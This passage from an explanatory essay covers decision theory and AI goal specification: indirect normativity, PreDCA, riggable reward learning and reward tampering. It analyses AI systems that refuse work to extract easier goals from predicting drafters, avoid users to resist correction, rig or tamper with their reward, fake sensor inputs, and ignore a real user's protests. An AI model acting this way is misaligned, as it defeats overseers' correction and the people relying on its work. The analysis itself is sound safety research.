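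Kosoy's model suggests a way to settle part of this dispute. It treats running a computationally demanding program as an act, like taking a box. The payoff then depends only on the agent's acts, as Yudkowsky and Soares require, and any agent that can refrain from simulating the predictor can get the million. But if an agent's design forces it to simulate the predictor, the problem is as unfair to that agent as one that pays only those who choose alphabetically.

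### When the simulation is approximate

So far, the agent has always known the forecast for certain. If its simulation can be wrong, its own choice may still tell it something about what is in box B. Suppose an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) initially expects the forecast to match its act with probability 0.99. Its simulation reports the forecast correctly with probability s, and errors in the simulation have nothing to do with the act. If the simulation reports a full box, the probability that the box really is full is

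One box: 0.99s / (0.99s + 0.01(1 − s))

Both boxes: 0.01s / (0.01s + 0.99(1 − s))

| Simulation's accuracy s | Box B full, given one box | Box B full, given both | Advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 99.9% | 8.3% | $914,546 |
| **0.99** | 99.99% | 50% | $498,898 |
| **0.999** | 99.999% | 91.0% | $89,154 |
| **0.9999** | 99.9999% | 99.0% | $8,803 |
| **0.99999** | 99.99999% | 99.9% | −$11 |

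If the simulation shows an empty box, the advantage is the same. At the usual stakes, the agent switches to taking both boxes only when its simulation makes fewer than about one error in 100,000. With $1 in box A and $3 in box B, the threshold is about one error in 200. An agent that improves its simulation from 99.99% to 99.999% accuracy would therefore start taking both boxes, and a predictor that foresaw this would stop filling box B.

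The calculation assumes that the agent's act is equally good evidence of the forecast before and after the simulation. This assumption may be false if the agent bases its choice on the simulation's report, because the act could then reflect the simulation's errors. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) takes both boxes however accurate the simulation is. If an agent has already committed to one-boxing, it takes one box regardless, so it gains nothing by improving its simulation.

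In the number game, errors in the simulation can also hurt the player it was supposed to help. In the version with payoffs of $1 and $2, let p be the probability that B predicts A correctly and gives the best reply. Writing 2 earns A $2p on average, because a wrong prediction leaves both players with nothing, while writing 1 always earns A $1. A should therefore write 2 only if B is right more than half the time.

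The larger game requires a slightly more accurate simulation. Suppose the agent writes 5 whenever it fails to predict the human. She can guarantee herself $5 by writing 5, while writing 9 earns her an average of 9p dollars, where p is the probability that the agent predicts her correctly. Writing 9 therefore earns her more on average only if p is greater than 5/9.

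## When the utility function is the output of a computation the agent can influence

In every problem so far, the agent wanted something definite, such as money or survival, and the forecast affected only how much of it the agent got. In a goal loop, the forecast also helps determine what the agent is trying to achieve. This can happen if designers define an AI system's goal as the result of other people's thinking, and those people think about the AI.

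Designers have reason to consider such definitions because nobody can write down everything people value, but it may be possible to describe a process that would work it out. *Indirect normativity*, a reference entry, defines its subject as attempts to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

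### A goal that other people work out

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a precise version of the idea. His definition starts with an emulation of a human, a program that reproduces how a particular brain works. It places this person in a hypothetical environment with enormous computing resources and lets them deliberate for a very long time. They might make copies of themselves or build AI systems to help. The real AI's utility function is whatever they finally decide on. We will call the people who write this final answer the drafters.

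*Indirect decision theory* expresses the same idea as a formula for the utility of a possible world w:

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection

Nobody has to carry out the reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the proposal to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. That definition is exact, and a mathematician can estimate n closely, even though no computer could ever count the primes one by one. Similarly, the AI would have to reason about what the drafters would probably decide, without simulating them.

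The AI may not be able to reason about the definition of its utility function. In an online discussion of Christiano's proposal, one commenter worried that the AI might use up everything within reach to compute the answer. Another hoped that an AI as clever as people could understand roughly what the definition was for, and learn about its drafters by watching real people or asking them questions. Christiano later raised the basic concern that an AI could be capable enough to acquire power and still be unable to reason about so abstract a definition. He had presented the proposal as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but he never thought it was an adequate way to control AI.

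### The drafters as predictors

The same discussion included an objection that would apply even to an AI that reasons about the drafters perfectly. A participant pointed out that the process could return a single number for the AI to maximise instead of a description of a goal. A commenter then asked whether the AI might influence the drafters into choosing a definition that is easy to maximise. After further thought, this commenter came to see this possibility as a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever the drafters are supposed to output.

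The drafters exist only in a definition, so the AI can't send them a message. But they know that an AI will act on their answer, and they have good reason to work out how it would respond to different answers. If they do this by modelling the AI, they are its predictors, and their forecast helps determine its goal.

The child who could ask either parent for a career goal had no reason to prefer the easier goal, because it didn't yet have either. An AI whose utility is the number returned by a computation already has the goal of making that number large, so it has a reason to prefer an easy definition to a faithful one if the easy one gives a larger number.

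### How a program without inputs can depend on a choice

It may still seem impossible to influence the drafters. Their deliberation takes no input, so its result is a mathematical fact. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, explains how an agent's choice can nevertheless matter to such a program. One of his examples is Newcomb's problem, given here in slightly simplified notation:

```
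def world():
    box_a = 1000
    box_b = 0 if agent2() == "both" else 1000000
    return box_b + (box_a if agent() == "both" else 0)
```

The program agent2() is the predictor. It always gives the same output as agent(), but its code may look completely different. agent(), agent2() and world() take no inputs, so no variable stands for the agent's choice.

Nesov regards it as a mistake to find where agent() appears in the code and consider changing its output only there. Doing so holds the content of box B fixed, so taking both boxes looks better, as in causal decision theory (CDT). The way a problem is written can encourage this mistake. In another version, he passes the agent's act to the world program as an explicit input. The program still calculates the same payoff, but the input makes the prediction easier to overlook. He recommends removing such inputs and having the agent work out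 every dependency from the definitions of the two programs.

The agent can influence the computation that outputs its utility function because it doesn't know its own output before it chooses. It can therefore search for proofs of what each output would lead to, as Slepnev's proof-based agent does. Nesov calls this kind of influence *ambient control* because an agent can have it wherever its output makes a provable difference, however far away the relevant computation is.

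In a follow-up, Nesov extends the account from programs to anything that axioms can define. An agent's *preference* is then a definition of its utility, and the agent tries to make the defined value as high as possible. It has to work from the definition without already knowing the value. If it knew the value and proved that some act implied a different one, it would reach a contradiction, just as Slepnev's agent would if it proved two payoffs for one act.

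Some definitions give an agent nothing to control, because every available act leads to the same result. Whether the drafters' decision is like this depends on what happens inside their deliberation. Here is an illustrative program in which it isn't:

```
def drafters():
    if agent2() == "refuse":
        return easy_goal
    return faithful_goal

def utility():
    goal = drafters()
    return score(goal, agent())
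```

Here agent() returns a policy of either refusing to work for the faithful goal or complying. This policy determines both which goal the drafters choose and how well the AI serves that goal. If the AI can prove that agent() and agent2() have the same output, it will take both effects into account.

Answering comments on his 2010 post, Nesov wrote that a formal agent's preference never changes, and that the agent can learn more about it only by working out its logical consequences. On this view, the AI in the example prefers from the start that utility() return a high number. It influences which goal that definition turns out to contain, but doesn't replace one goal with another.

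### When refusing pays

Whether an AI gains by refusing depends on how accurate the drafters' forecast is. Suppose the drafters have found a goal that faithfully expresses what people want, but would rather give the AI an easy and fairly harmless goal than have it do nothing. They give it the easy goal if they forecast that it will refuse to work for the faithful one, and the faithful goal otherwise. Suppose also that pursuing the easy goal is worth 10, pursuing the faithful goal is worth 6, and refusing to pursue the faithful goal is worth 0. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the discussion.

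| | Forecast: refuse, so the goal is easy | Forecast: comply, so the goal is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **AI's policy is to refuse** | 10 | 0 |
| **AI's policy is to comply** | 10 | 6 |

Let r be the accuracy of the forecast, and suppose it is the same for both policies. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the policies have these values:

Refuse: r × 10 + (1 − r) × 0 = 10r

Comply: r × 6 + (1 − r) × 10 = 10 − 4r

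Refusing is better when 14r is greater than 10, which means when r is above 5/7, or about 0.714.

| Accuracy r | Value of refusing | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 5 | 8 |
| **0.6** | 6 | 7.6 |
| **0.714** | 7.14 | 7.14 |
| **0.9** | 9 | 6.4 |
| **1** | 10 | 6 |

In Newcomb's problem at the usual stakes, a predictor barely better than a coin toss was enough to change what EDT recommends. The accuracy threshold is higher here because a refusing AI loses everything if the forecast is wrong, while a compliant AI gains from a wrong forecast. At an accuracy of 0.6, forecasting errors give a compliant AI the easy goal 40% of the time.

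If the easy goal is worth E and the faithful goal F, with E greater than F, the threshold is E/(2E − F). It falls to about 0.515 if the easy goal is worth 100 instead of 10, and rises to 0.875 if it is worth only 7. If both goals are worth the same, refusing never has the higher value. The drafters could therefore remove the incentive to refuse by adjusting the scales so that the AI can score equally well on either goal. To do this, they would again need a forecast about the AI, in this case of how well it could do on each goal.

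CDT treats the drafters' choice as settled and recommends complying, since refusing gains nothing if the goal is easy and loses 6 if it is faithful. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing only if the forecast depends closely enough on the AI's decision procedure. If the forecast matches the output of that procedure with probability c and is otherwise a coin toss, FDT recommends refusing when c is above 3/7, or about 0.43. If the drafters base their forecast only on how AI systems of this general type tend to behave, FDT recommends complying, even if the forecast is 90% accurate.

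CDT's advice becomes less certain if the drafters run a conscious simulation of the AI, as in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the AI thinks it is equally likely to be the real system or the simulation, and cares about the real system's score either way. If it expects the other copy to comply, it values refusing at 5 and complying at 6. If it expects the other copy to refuse, it values refusing at 10 and complying at 5. Both policies are therefore ratifiable, and the AI's choice depends on what it expects its copy to do.

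*Indirect decision theory* argues that people can also leave it to AI to understand decision theory. That would be risky here, because the AI needs some way of choosing before it has worked out the right one. If it starts with EDT or FDT, it may already have a reason to refuse.

### Drafters who don't look

The first commenter to answer the objection said that an AI can't control people who don't listen to it, and wanted the drafters' process to take no input and produce its result blindly. The drafters also shouldn't run the AI inside their process, but the commenter saw no new problem there, since they shouldn't run any other dangerous AI inside it either.

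Both requirements are necessary. The illustrative drafters() program takes no input, yet the AI can influence it through agent2(). A blind process must not contain anything that tracks the AI's policy. Suppose such a process grants the easy goal with probability e, for reasons unrelated to the AI. The values are then

Refuse: 10e

Comply: 10e + 6(1 − e)

so complying is better by 6(1 − e), and refusing can never gain anything. The drafters' success rate doesn't matter. If they always expected compliance, they would be right about every compliant AI, but an AI that refused would still get the faithful goal and score 0.

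It is harder to say what would make human drafters blind. They know that an AI will maximise whatever they write, and after centuries of thought they would probably know a lot about such systems. This general knowledge gives an FDT agent nothing to control, but an EDT agent could still treat its own policy as evidence of what the drafters expect.

Christiano replied that he expected the drafters to let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because that is how they would control it. They could also write a utility function that refers to the AI, which he thought made no real difference. The commenter who had proposed the blind process replied that the AI is supposed to control the value of its utility, since that is what maximising means, but it shouldn't control the people who define that utility.

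The commenter who raised the original objection thought that Christiano saw this distinction as only a precaution, which the drafters might drop once they understood enough theory. The drafters could then simulate part of the AI to see what it would do under different definitions. They might even choose a definition that doesn't describe their values at all but leads the AI to rebuild itself as a system that shares them.

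Refusing to look is also risky, because a definition may contain mistakes that only appear when something powerful optimises for it. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, which Christiano's proposal partly inspired, describes possible futures that satisfy every test people have set but are terrible. An unconstrained search through all possible futures would eventually find some, and people who inspected them would be deceived. If the drafters could predict which future the AI would pick, they would have some chance of noticing the problem and changing the definition.

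However, the drafters can simulate the AI without giving in to it. In the refusal example, the harm comes from the rule that rewards a forecast of refusal. If the drafters see that the AI would refuse and give it the faithful goal anyway, it gains nothing by refusing. But they would then be left with an idle AI, which they had wanted to avoid.

The drafters are in a position like that of the agent in the number game, where the human can claim $9 of the $10 because the agent can simulate her. The drafters have far more computing power than the AI, so they can foresee whatever it settles on, and they do worse if they always give the best reply to it. An AI that works out the drafters' answer exactly before it chooses is easier to deal with, because once it knows that its goal is the faithful one, it can only lose by refusing.

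### Ignoring one's influence

Another possible fix is to change the AI instead of the drafters. *maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* develops an idea from the researcher Chris Olah. Suppose an AI's act A can affect both its reward C and the program B that determines the reward. The designer wants the AI to choose A for its effect on C, ignoring any effect that goes through B. In the refusal example, B would be the drafters' decision. An AI that treated this decision as unaffected by its own policy would reason as if the drafters were blind, and would comply.

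An agent designed like this can badly misjudge how well it will do. A commenter on the proposal imagined an AI that outputs 0 or 1 and scores 1 if an opponent outputs the other digit. The opponent sees the AI's output first and always copies it, so the AI always scores 0. If the AI ignores its effect on the opponent, it considers a fair coin toss the best choice and expects an average score of 0.5. The mistake is harmless here because no choice would score more than 0, but it would be harmful if the AI also had to decide how much to pay to play.

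Christiano later described a different kind of indirect definition, which relies on people much more like those in the real world. These people live in futures the AI could bring about, protected by their AI, and are asked what they want to happen next. Through a chain of delegation, the answers of people further along determine how the AI should judge its present choices. Ideally, nobody in the chain could tell that they were helping to define a utility function, so they would have no reason to bargain with the AI over it.

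But these people can have a stake in their own answers. If they realise that something went wrong earlier, reporting it may lead the AI to choose a different future, in which they never exist. Christiano acknowledged that they might therefore hide the problem, and that he didn't know how to deal with this. They might also look for signs that a possible future is their own and favour it for that reason. The drafters of 2012 had no such incentive, because they would have existed whatever they reported.

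People who live alongside the AI are also exposed to what it does. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that avoids asking its programmer a question because it expects an answer it won't like. This agent influences a learning process through ordinary causation.

### Finding the user among an AI's precursors

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal, PreDCA, tries to base the AI's goal on people whose preferences it had no chance to affect. The name stands for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI would proceed roughly like this:

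1. It considers hypotheses about the universe and works out which programs are running according to each one.
2. It identifies which of these programs are agents and infers their utility functions.
3. It looks for its *precursors*, meaning agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently.
4. It discards the hypothesis if any precursor is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI.
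5. Otherwise, it combines the utility functions of the human precursors and acts on the result.

A program is "running", in the sense used here, if the world would look different had the program's output been different. For example, a program that checks whether some enormous number is prime isn't running if nothing would have changed had it given the opposite answer. People count as programs too, because what they do depends on the computations their brains carry out.

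To infer an agent's goal, Kosoy compares its policy with policies chosen at random. Let p(U) be the probability that a random policy would do at least as well as the agent's own, as judged by the utility function U. The agent's skill at pursuing U is

g(U) = −log₂ p(U)

so an agent that only one random policy in 1,024 could match has a skill of 10 bits. A candidate utility function then gets a probability proportional to

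2^(−K(U)) / p(U) = 2^(g(U) − K(U))

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U. The penalty for length is meant to exclude elaborate descriptions such as "wants to be exactly the table it already is", which any table satisfies perfectly.

A reader of one summary of PreDCA wondered whether its penalty for complex utility functions is large enough. If a person's brain takes k bits to describe, the utility function "do exactly what this person does" has a penalty of about k. If all sequences of n yes-or-no choices are equally likely, a random policy matches the person with probability 2^(−n), so this useless utility function gets n bits for skill and scores n − k. Each further choice adds a full bit to its score. A genuine goal gains less from choices that don't matter to it, so the useless function would eventually outscore it. This result depends on the distribution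 of random policies the AI uses for comparison. If a policy that takes k bits to describe has a probability of about 2^(−k), the useless function's skill can't rise much above k, and its score stays near zero.

PreDCA would treat the refusal example differently from Christiano's definition, because it looks for what the drafters want, while his definition uses whatever they finally write down. Drafters who grant an easy goal to avoid a refusal still want the faithful one. If the AI can infer this from how they would behave in various circumstances, it can't improve its score by making them give in. If it mistook the concession for a preference, it would again have an incentive to make them give in.

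### Why the AI can't create its own users

An AI that served whoever it found in the world might try to fill it with people who are easy to please. PreDCA excludes such people by considering the user at a moment before the AI existed, so later changes to the user's mind don't affect the goal. Also, if the AI modified people, only their earlier selves would count as precursors.

Kosoy's test for running programs also excludes any agent whose existence depends on what the AI does. The AI applies the test to a hypothesis without assuming that it will follow any particular policy. If a program would run only under certain policies, the hypothesis leaves open whether it runs, so the AI doesn't count it as running. An agent that doesn't count as running can't be a precursor, even if it would be pleased with the AI for creating it.

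The definition of a precursor causes trouble in the opposite case, when a hypothesis makes it certain that someone creates the AI. To check whether this person is a precursor, the AI has to suppose that they act differently and that its code therefore never runs. This contradicts the hypothesis, so the test gives no usable answer. Kosoy suggested that this might not matter, because such a definite hypothesis may be too complex to receive much weight. She added that the creator may have decided whether to build the AI by predicting its behaviour, like the programmer who would only run an agent that planted flowers. In that case, the hypothesis doesn't settle the AI's existence in advance, and the test works. She also suggested repeating the test with vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the creator's decision open.

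### Simulators who could pose as the user

The AI may also consider hypotheses in which it lives inside a simulation. Whoever runs the simulation could have chosen not to, which makes them a precursor. An AI that gave such a hypothesis enough weight might conclude that the simulator was its user. A sufficiently plausible hypothesis would change what the AI does even if no simulator existed. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's proposal had raised a similar worry, that an AI that believed itself simulated might draw very different conclusions about its goal if the simulator had perverse motives.

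PreDCA's classification step would discard hypotheses with suspicious precursors, but Kosoy has no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier. She therefore added another test to pick out the precursor in closest contact with the AI. A real user almost immediately sees what the AI displays, and the AI soon registers how the user responds. Kosoy would measure this contact by how much one agent's observations would reveal about the other's actions if those actions were random. The AI would set a time limit short enough that only the user could complete an exchange with it in that time.

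A questioner suggested that simulators could alter the simulated world so that they fell within the limit and the user didn't. Kosoy answered that a simulation has to reproduce everything the AI can observe, because otherwise the AI's observations would refute the hypothesis. The simulation must therefore compute how the AI and the user respond to each other, so it can't make their contact less close.

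The questioner replied that this holds only if the AI knows every detail of its surroundings. A simulator could make tiny changes to things the AI is uncertain about, such as parts of the user's brain, and so delay the user's responses. Kosoy answered that a user who responded slightly later would still be within the limit. She was more concerned that a simulation might model the user so crudely that the AI no longer recognised the user as an agent. The AI might then need a definition of an agent broad enough to include rough models of people. Alternatively, a crude model might always be an agent itself, with much the same goals as the user.

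The questioner also doubted that any training method could rule out every attack of this kind, since there are so many possible hypotheses. Kosoy replied that some cryptographic protocols resist every attack in a vast space, as long as their assumptions and certain conjectures about computation hold. She hopes to turn her informal arguments into a similar theorem. So far, she has argued that particular attacks would be difficult, but hasn't proved that all of them would fail.

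Kosoy conjectures that two agents in the same universe will reach compatible beliefs about it if they start from compatible beliefs, each can see what the other sees, and neither has a privileged place in that universe. If this is true, the AI would not need to filter hypotheses, because it would accept only those that the user should also accept, and these would identify the user correctly. To mislead the AI, a simulator would have to fool the user in the same way.

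Kosoy noted that the theorem might also require the two agents to have similar utility functions. The argument would then be circular, because the AI would be guaranteed to adopt the user's goals only if it adopted the user's goals. The rules for the conforming agent written without "not" were circular in the same way. Kosoy thinks the argument's circularity may be resolvable, as it is for two programs in a prisoner's dilemma that each cooperate if they can prove the other will. Löb's theorem guarantees that both programs find the proof, but nobody has yet shown that anything similar holds for an AI and its user.

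If the AI misidentified its user, the mistake would be hard to correct. Kosoy lists as a weakness of PreDCA that an AI confident it has identified its users would defer to them only as far as the utility function it inferred required. If it had identified a simulator as its user, the real user's protests would not in themselves give it a reason to change course.

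## When a robot learns its reward function while acting

An AI might influence the definition of its goal without physical contact with anyone. Influencing the goal is easier for a robot that has to find out what its owner wants, because its actions can change the answer it gets. *Reward function learning the value function* presents Stuart Armstrong's example of a household robot that has just been switched on. It can specialise in cooking or washing, but doesn't yet know which is its task.

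### The household robot

The robot moves between six squares, one step per turn, and starts in the middle. There are two uncooked pizzas one step north and a mud splatter one step south. A lever one step west sets the robot's task to washing, and a lever two steps east sets it to cooking. When the robot enters a square, it does the job or pulls the lever there. It ends the episode by walking into a wall. A state consists of the robot's position, the number of uncooked pizzas (0, 1 or 2) and whether the mud is still there. That makes 6 × 3 × 2 = 36 states, plus one for a finished episode.

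The cooking reward function gives 0.5 for each pizza cooked, and the washing reward function gives 0.5 for removing the splatter. Both deduct 0.05 for every turn until the episode ends. The lever the robot pulled last determines its task, and until it pulls one, each task has a probability of one half. A robot that knew it should cook would score 0.95 by going north and stopping, while one that knew it should wash would score 0.45 by going south and stopping.

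The robot tries to maximise the reward function it ends up with:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(R | h) · R(h)

The outer sum runs over complete histories h, meaning everything the robot does and observes, and the inner sum runs over the candidate reward functions R.

| Policy | Final task | V | Score for cooking | Score for washing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cook, set the lever to cooking, stop** | cooking | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
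| **Cook, wash, stop** | undecided | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| **Cook, stop** | undecided | 0.45 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| **Wash, set the lever to washing, stop** | washing | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.35 |

The best policy by the robot's own measure is to cook and then walk to the cooking lever. The walk makes no pizzas and lowers the reward by 0.15, but it raises the credit for the pizzas from half to full. Yet cooking, washing and stopping would score higher under both reward functions.

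Changing how the robot counts its rewards doesn't help. If it ignores past rewards, it starts with the same plan, but once it has cooked the pizzas it no longer has a reason to visit the lever. It then scores 0.6 or 0.25, depending on which new plan it picks, instead of the 0.8 it expected. If it foresees this, it washes the mud first to remove the temptation, then sets the lever, then cooks, and scores 0.65. If it counts each reward according to its task at that moment, it sets the lever to cooking and cooks, then sets the lever to washing and washes, for a total of 1.05.

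*Reward function learning*, the sequel, replaces the levers with an owner who waits two steps east and has already decided what she wants, so the robot can no longer gain by influencing the answer. In the sequel, the robot goes to ask her, which earns it 0.75 if she wants cooking and 0.25 if she wants washing. With the rewards above, however, it would do better to cook and wash without asking, which earns 0.85 or 0.35 respectively. Here that is also better for the owner in either case.

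### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process ρ as any rule that takes a complete history h and gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ). The definition covers levers as well as lessons. Reward functions can be averaged like numbers, so each history has an expected reward function:

e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R

Let ξ be the agent's prior over possible environments μ. The process is *unriggable* if, after any partial history g, the sum

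Σ P(h | g, π, ξ) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. The agent can still expect to learn something, but no policy shifts the average of what it expects to learn.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule η assigns reward functions to environments in such a way that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ),

where the sum runs over environments. The agent's history then matters only as evidence about which environment it is in, and the environment determines the reward function.

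The child in the earlier example could pick its own career goal by choosing which parent to ask, so its learning process was riggable. Suppose instead that the parents have agreed on an answer, and the child thinks the two careers are equally likely. Asking either parent reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable.

Now suppose all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Whichever parent the child asks, it has an even chance of hearing "banker", so the process is unriggable. But no rule η can produce this process. Consider the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it becomes certain that it should be a banker, so η has to assign banking to every environment that is still possible, including this one. If it asks the father and hears "doctor", then by the same reasoning η has to assign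 medicine to this environment, which contradicts the first assignment.

This gap allows manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the reward if its side loses. The reward function for a white win has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

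### What follows from the definitions

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The average of e(h) over the possible histories equals the average of η's reward functions over the environments that are still possible, and that average doesn't depend on the agent's future policy.

The converse holds only in expectation. For every unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function for every history, although it may need a larger set of environments. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives an intuitive version for the child whose parents answer independently. Suppose a ghost has an opinion about the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. Every question and answer has the same probability as before, but the answer now depends only on the ghost's opinion, which the child can't affect.

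The paper also finds an equivalent process without adding any environments. If both parents would say "banker", it assigns 1.5 times the banking reward minus 0.5 times the medical reward. If they would disagree, it assigns half of each. A child who hears "banker" considers these two cases equally likely, so the expected reward is the banking reward alone. The construction is valid, but few parents who both said "banker" would want their child penalised for practising medicine. It also doesn't improve the agent's behaviour. Two processes with the same expected reward functions have the same best policies, so the chess player still loses on purpose.

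An unriggable process is also fragile if it is influenceable. When the parents' answers are independent, the process is unriggable only if the child considers the two kinds of disagreement equally likely. If the child finds a diary showing that the mother would say "banker", asking her makes banking certain, while asking the father still leaves an even chance of medicine. The child can now rig the outcome. If the banking reward is 10 and the medical reward is 1, asking the mother has an expected value of 10 and asking the father 5.5. By contrast, a diary revealing the ghost's opinion would equally change what the child expected to hear from each parent.

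Riggable processes can also fail in a stranger way. This can happen in the example of the child whose mother would say "banker" and whose father would say "doctor", if both reward functions include a penalty of 1 for asking the mother.

| | Banking reward | Medical reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask the mother** | 9 | 0 |
| **Ask the father** | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father gives a higher reward in both columns. But asking the mother makes the banking reward the one that applies, so the child compares 9 for asking her with 1 for asking him, and asks her. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*.

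If the learning process is unriggable, the agent won't choose policy B when policy A is certain to score higher under every candidate reward function. For each reward function, we can pick a threshold between the two policies' scores. The average threshold is the same under both policies, since neither changes the expected reward function. On average, A scores above this threshold and B scores below it, so the agent chooses A.

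The paper also proves that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A riggable process may therefore be harmless with its actual rewards, but only because those rewards happen to give the agent no reason to make that sacrifice.

### Learning from what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues' main remedy is to define the reward by a counterfactual. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in an hour can write one itself. If it is told to maximise the reward that someone *would* have written had nobody switched it on, writing one itself gives it no information about that reward. In general, the designer picks a default policy and uses the reward function the agent would have learned by following it. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

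The paper tests the idea in a small grid. The agent starts one step each from some money, a stethoscope and the father, and two steps from the mother. The money gives a reward of 10 if the career is banker, the stethoscope gives 1 if it is doctor, and each turn subtracts 0.1. Until it asks someone, the agent gives each career a probability of one half. The default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counts as correct.

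| What the agent believes | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | True score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mother says banker, father doctor** | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| **Both say doctor** | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| **All four combinations equally likely** | asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
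| **The parents agree** | asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the standard agent asks a question even though it already knows the answer, because banking becomes its official goal only once it hears that answer. In the second row, it avoids asking because it knows it wouldn't like the answer. When the parents' answers are independent, it asks the father because he is closer, and half the time he disagrees with the mother.

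The counterfactual agent avoids all three mistakes, but the mother's answer counts as correct in the experiment only because the default policy leads to her. If that policy led to the father, the correct career in the top row would be medicine. The method leaves the choice of whose answer counts to the designer rather than the agent.

The paper also describes an algebraic repair, which adjusts the reward functions until no policy changes their average. Suppose one act makes cooking the robot's task, while another leaves the choice between cooking and washing to a coin toss. If the first act is the default, the adjusted rewards after the coin toss must also average to the cooking reward. When the coin picks washing, the robot gets an equal mixture of the two rewards. When it picks cooking, the robot gets 1.5 times the cooking reward minus 0.5 times the washing reward, so it loses points for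 cleaning up mud. The repaired process is unriggable, but it can penalise the robot for something that was good or harmless under both original reward functions.

### Reward tampering and its remedies

A robot that can reach the machinery that computes its reward can change its goals without a lever. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns a reward for admitting users who know a password. If the bot can talk to users, it might tell them the password while supposedly asking for it. This rigs what the bot learns about who has the right to enter, and it also tampers with the process that rewards it.

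*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of *reward tampering*. In the first, an agent changes its reward function, either by rewriting the code or by influencing the feedback used to train it. In the second, the agent changes the information the reward function receives. For example, a self-driving car could exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived without driving anywhere.

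In the main example, an agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly rewards it for rocks. The user will correct the mistake if the agent passes her. The agent can also step on two floor tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard learner sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

| Design | What the agent does | Main cost |
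|---|---|---|
| **Current reward, planning for later changes** | avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks | resists correction |
| **Current reward, ignoring later changes** | doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and gathers diamonds | doesn't prepare for corrections |
| **Direct learning** | visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds | needs a correct model of the user's feedback |
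| **Counterfactual reward** | predicts the correction and gathers diamonds | may ignore corrections the default policy wouldn't have led to |

Under both current-reward designs, the agent judges future events by its present reward function, so it gains nothing by artificially raising its future rewards. The designs differ in what the agent assumes about its later actions. If an agent that now gathers rocks expects a corrected version of itself to gather diamonds, it has a reason to prevent the correction. If it plans as though it would always pursue its present goal, it has no such reason, but it may waste effort, for example by carrying rocks to the goal area and having to carry them out again after a correction.

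Armstrong's household robot behaves in much the same way if the cooking lever is in the room with the pizzas and the washing lever is in the room with the mud. It plans to do both jobs, which would earn a reward of 0.6 by its initial mixture of goals. But cooking also pulls the cooking lever, so the robot stops after cooking, having earned only 0.45 by that initial mixture.

Both designs assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. This assumption may fail for an agent that faces a predictor. If others can read the agent's reward function, the agent may want to change that function to convince them that it will cooperate, just as an agent in Newcomb's problem gains by being a predictable one-boxer.

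Direct learning treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. Under assumptions similar to those for the current-reward designs, the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. The agent could still behave undesirably, for example by forcing the user to answer questions. Counterfactual learners have a similar incentive to seek information, and both methods can require a lot of computation.

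Everitt and colleagues also suggest a combination in which the agent learns the intended reward function but plans as though nobody would ever change its learning process. The agent then has no reason to stop the user from changing that process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function.

None of these designs prevents an agent from faking the information its reward function receives. In another version of the grid, an agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, since the agent needs accurate beliefs to plan. For this to work, the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations must sometimes reveal whether it has finished the task.

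### When the robot is wrong about its owner

Whether a learning process is riggable or influenceable depends on the agent's prior ξ, which may be wrong. Suppose the agent in the grid is sure that its parents agree, when in fact the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Under this prior, its learning process is uninfluenceable. The agent asks the father because he is closer, without trying to steer the answer, but this choice determines what it learns. It then collects the stethoscope and scores −0.3 by the mother's standard, while the counterfactual agent that knew her answer scored 9.9.

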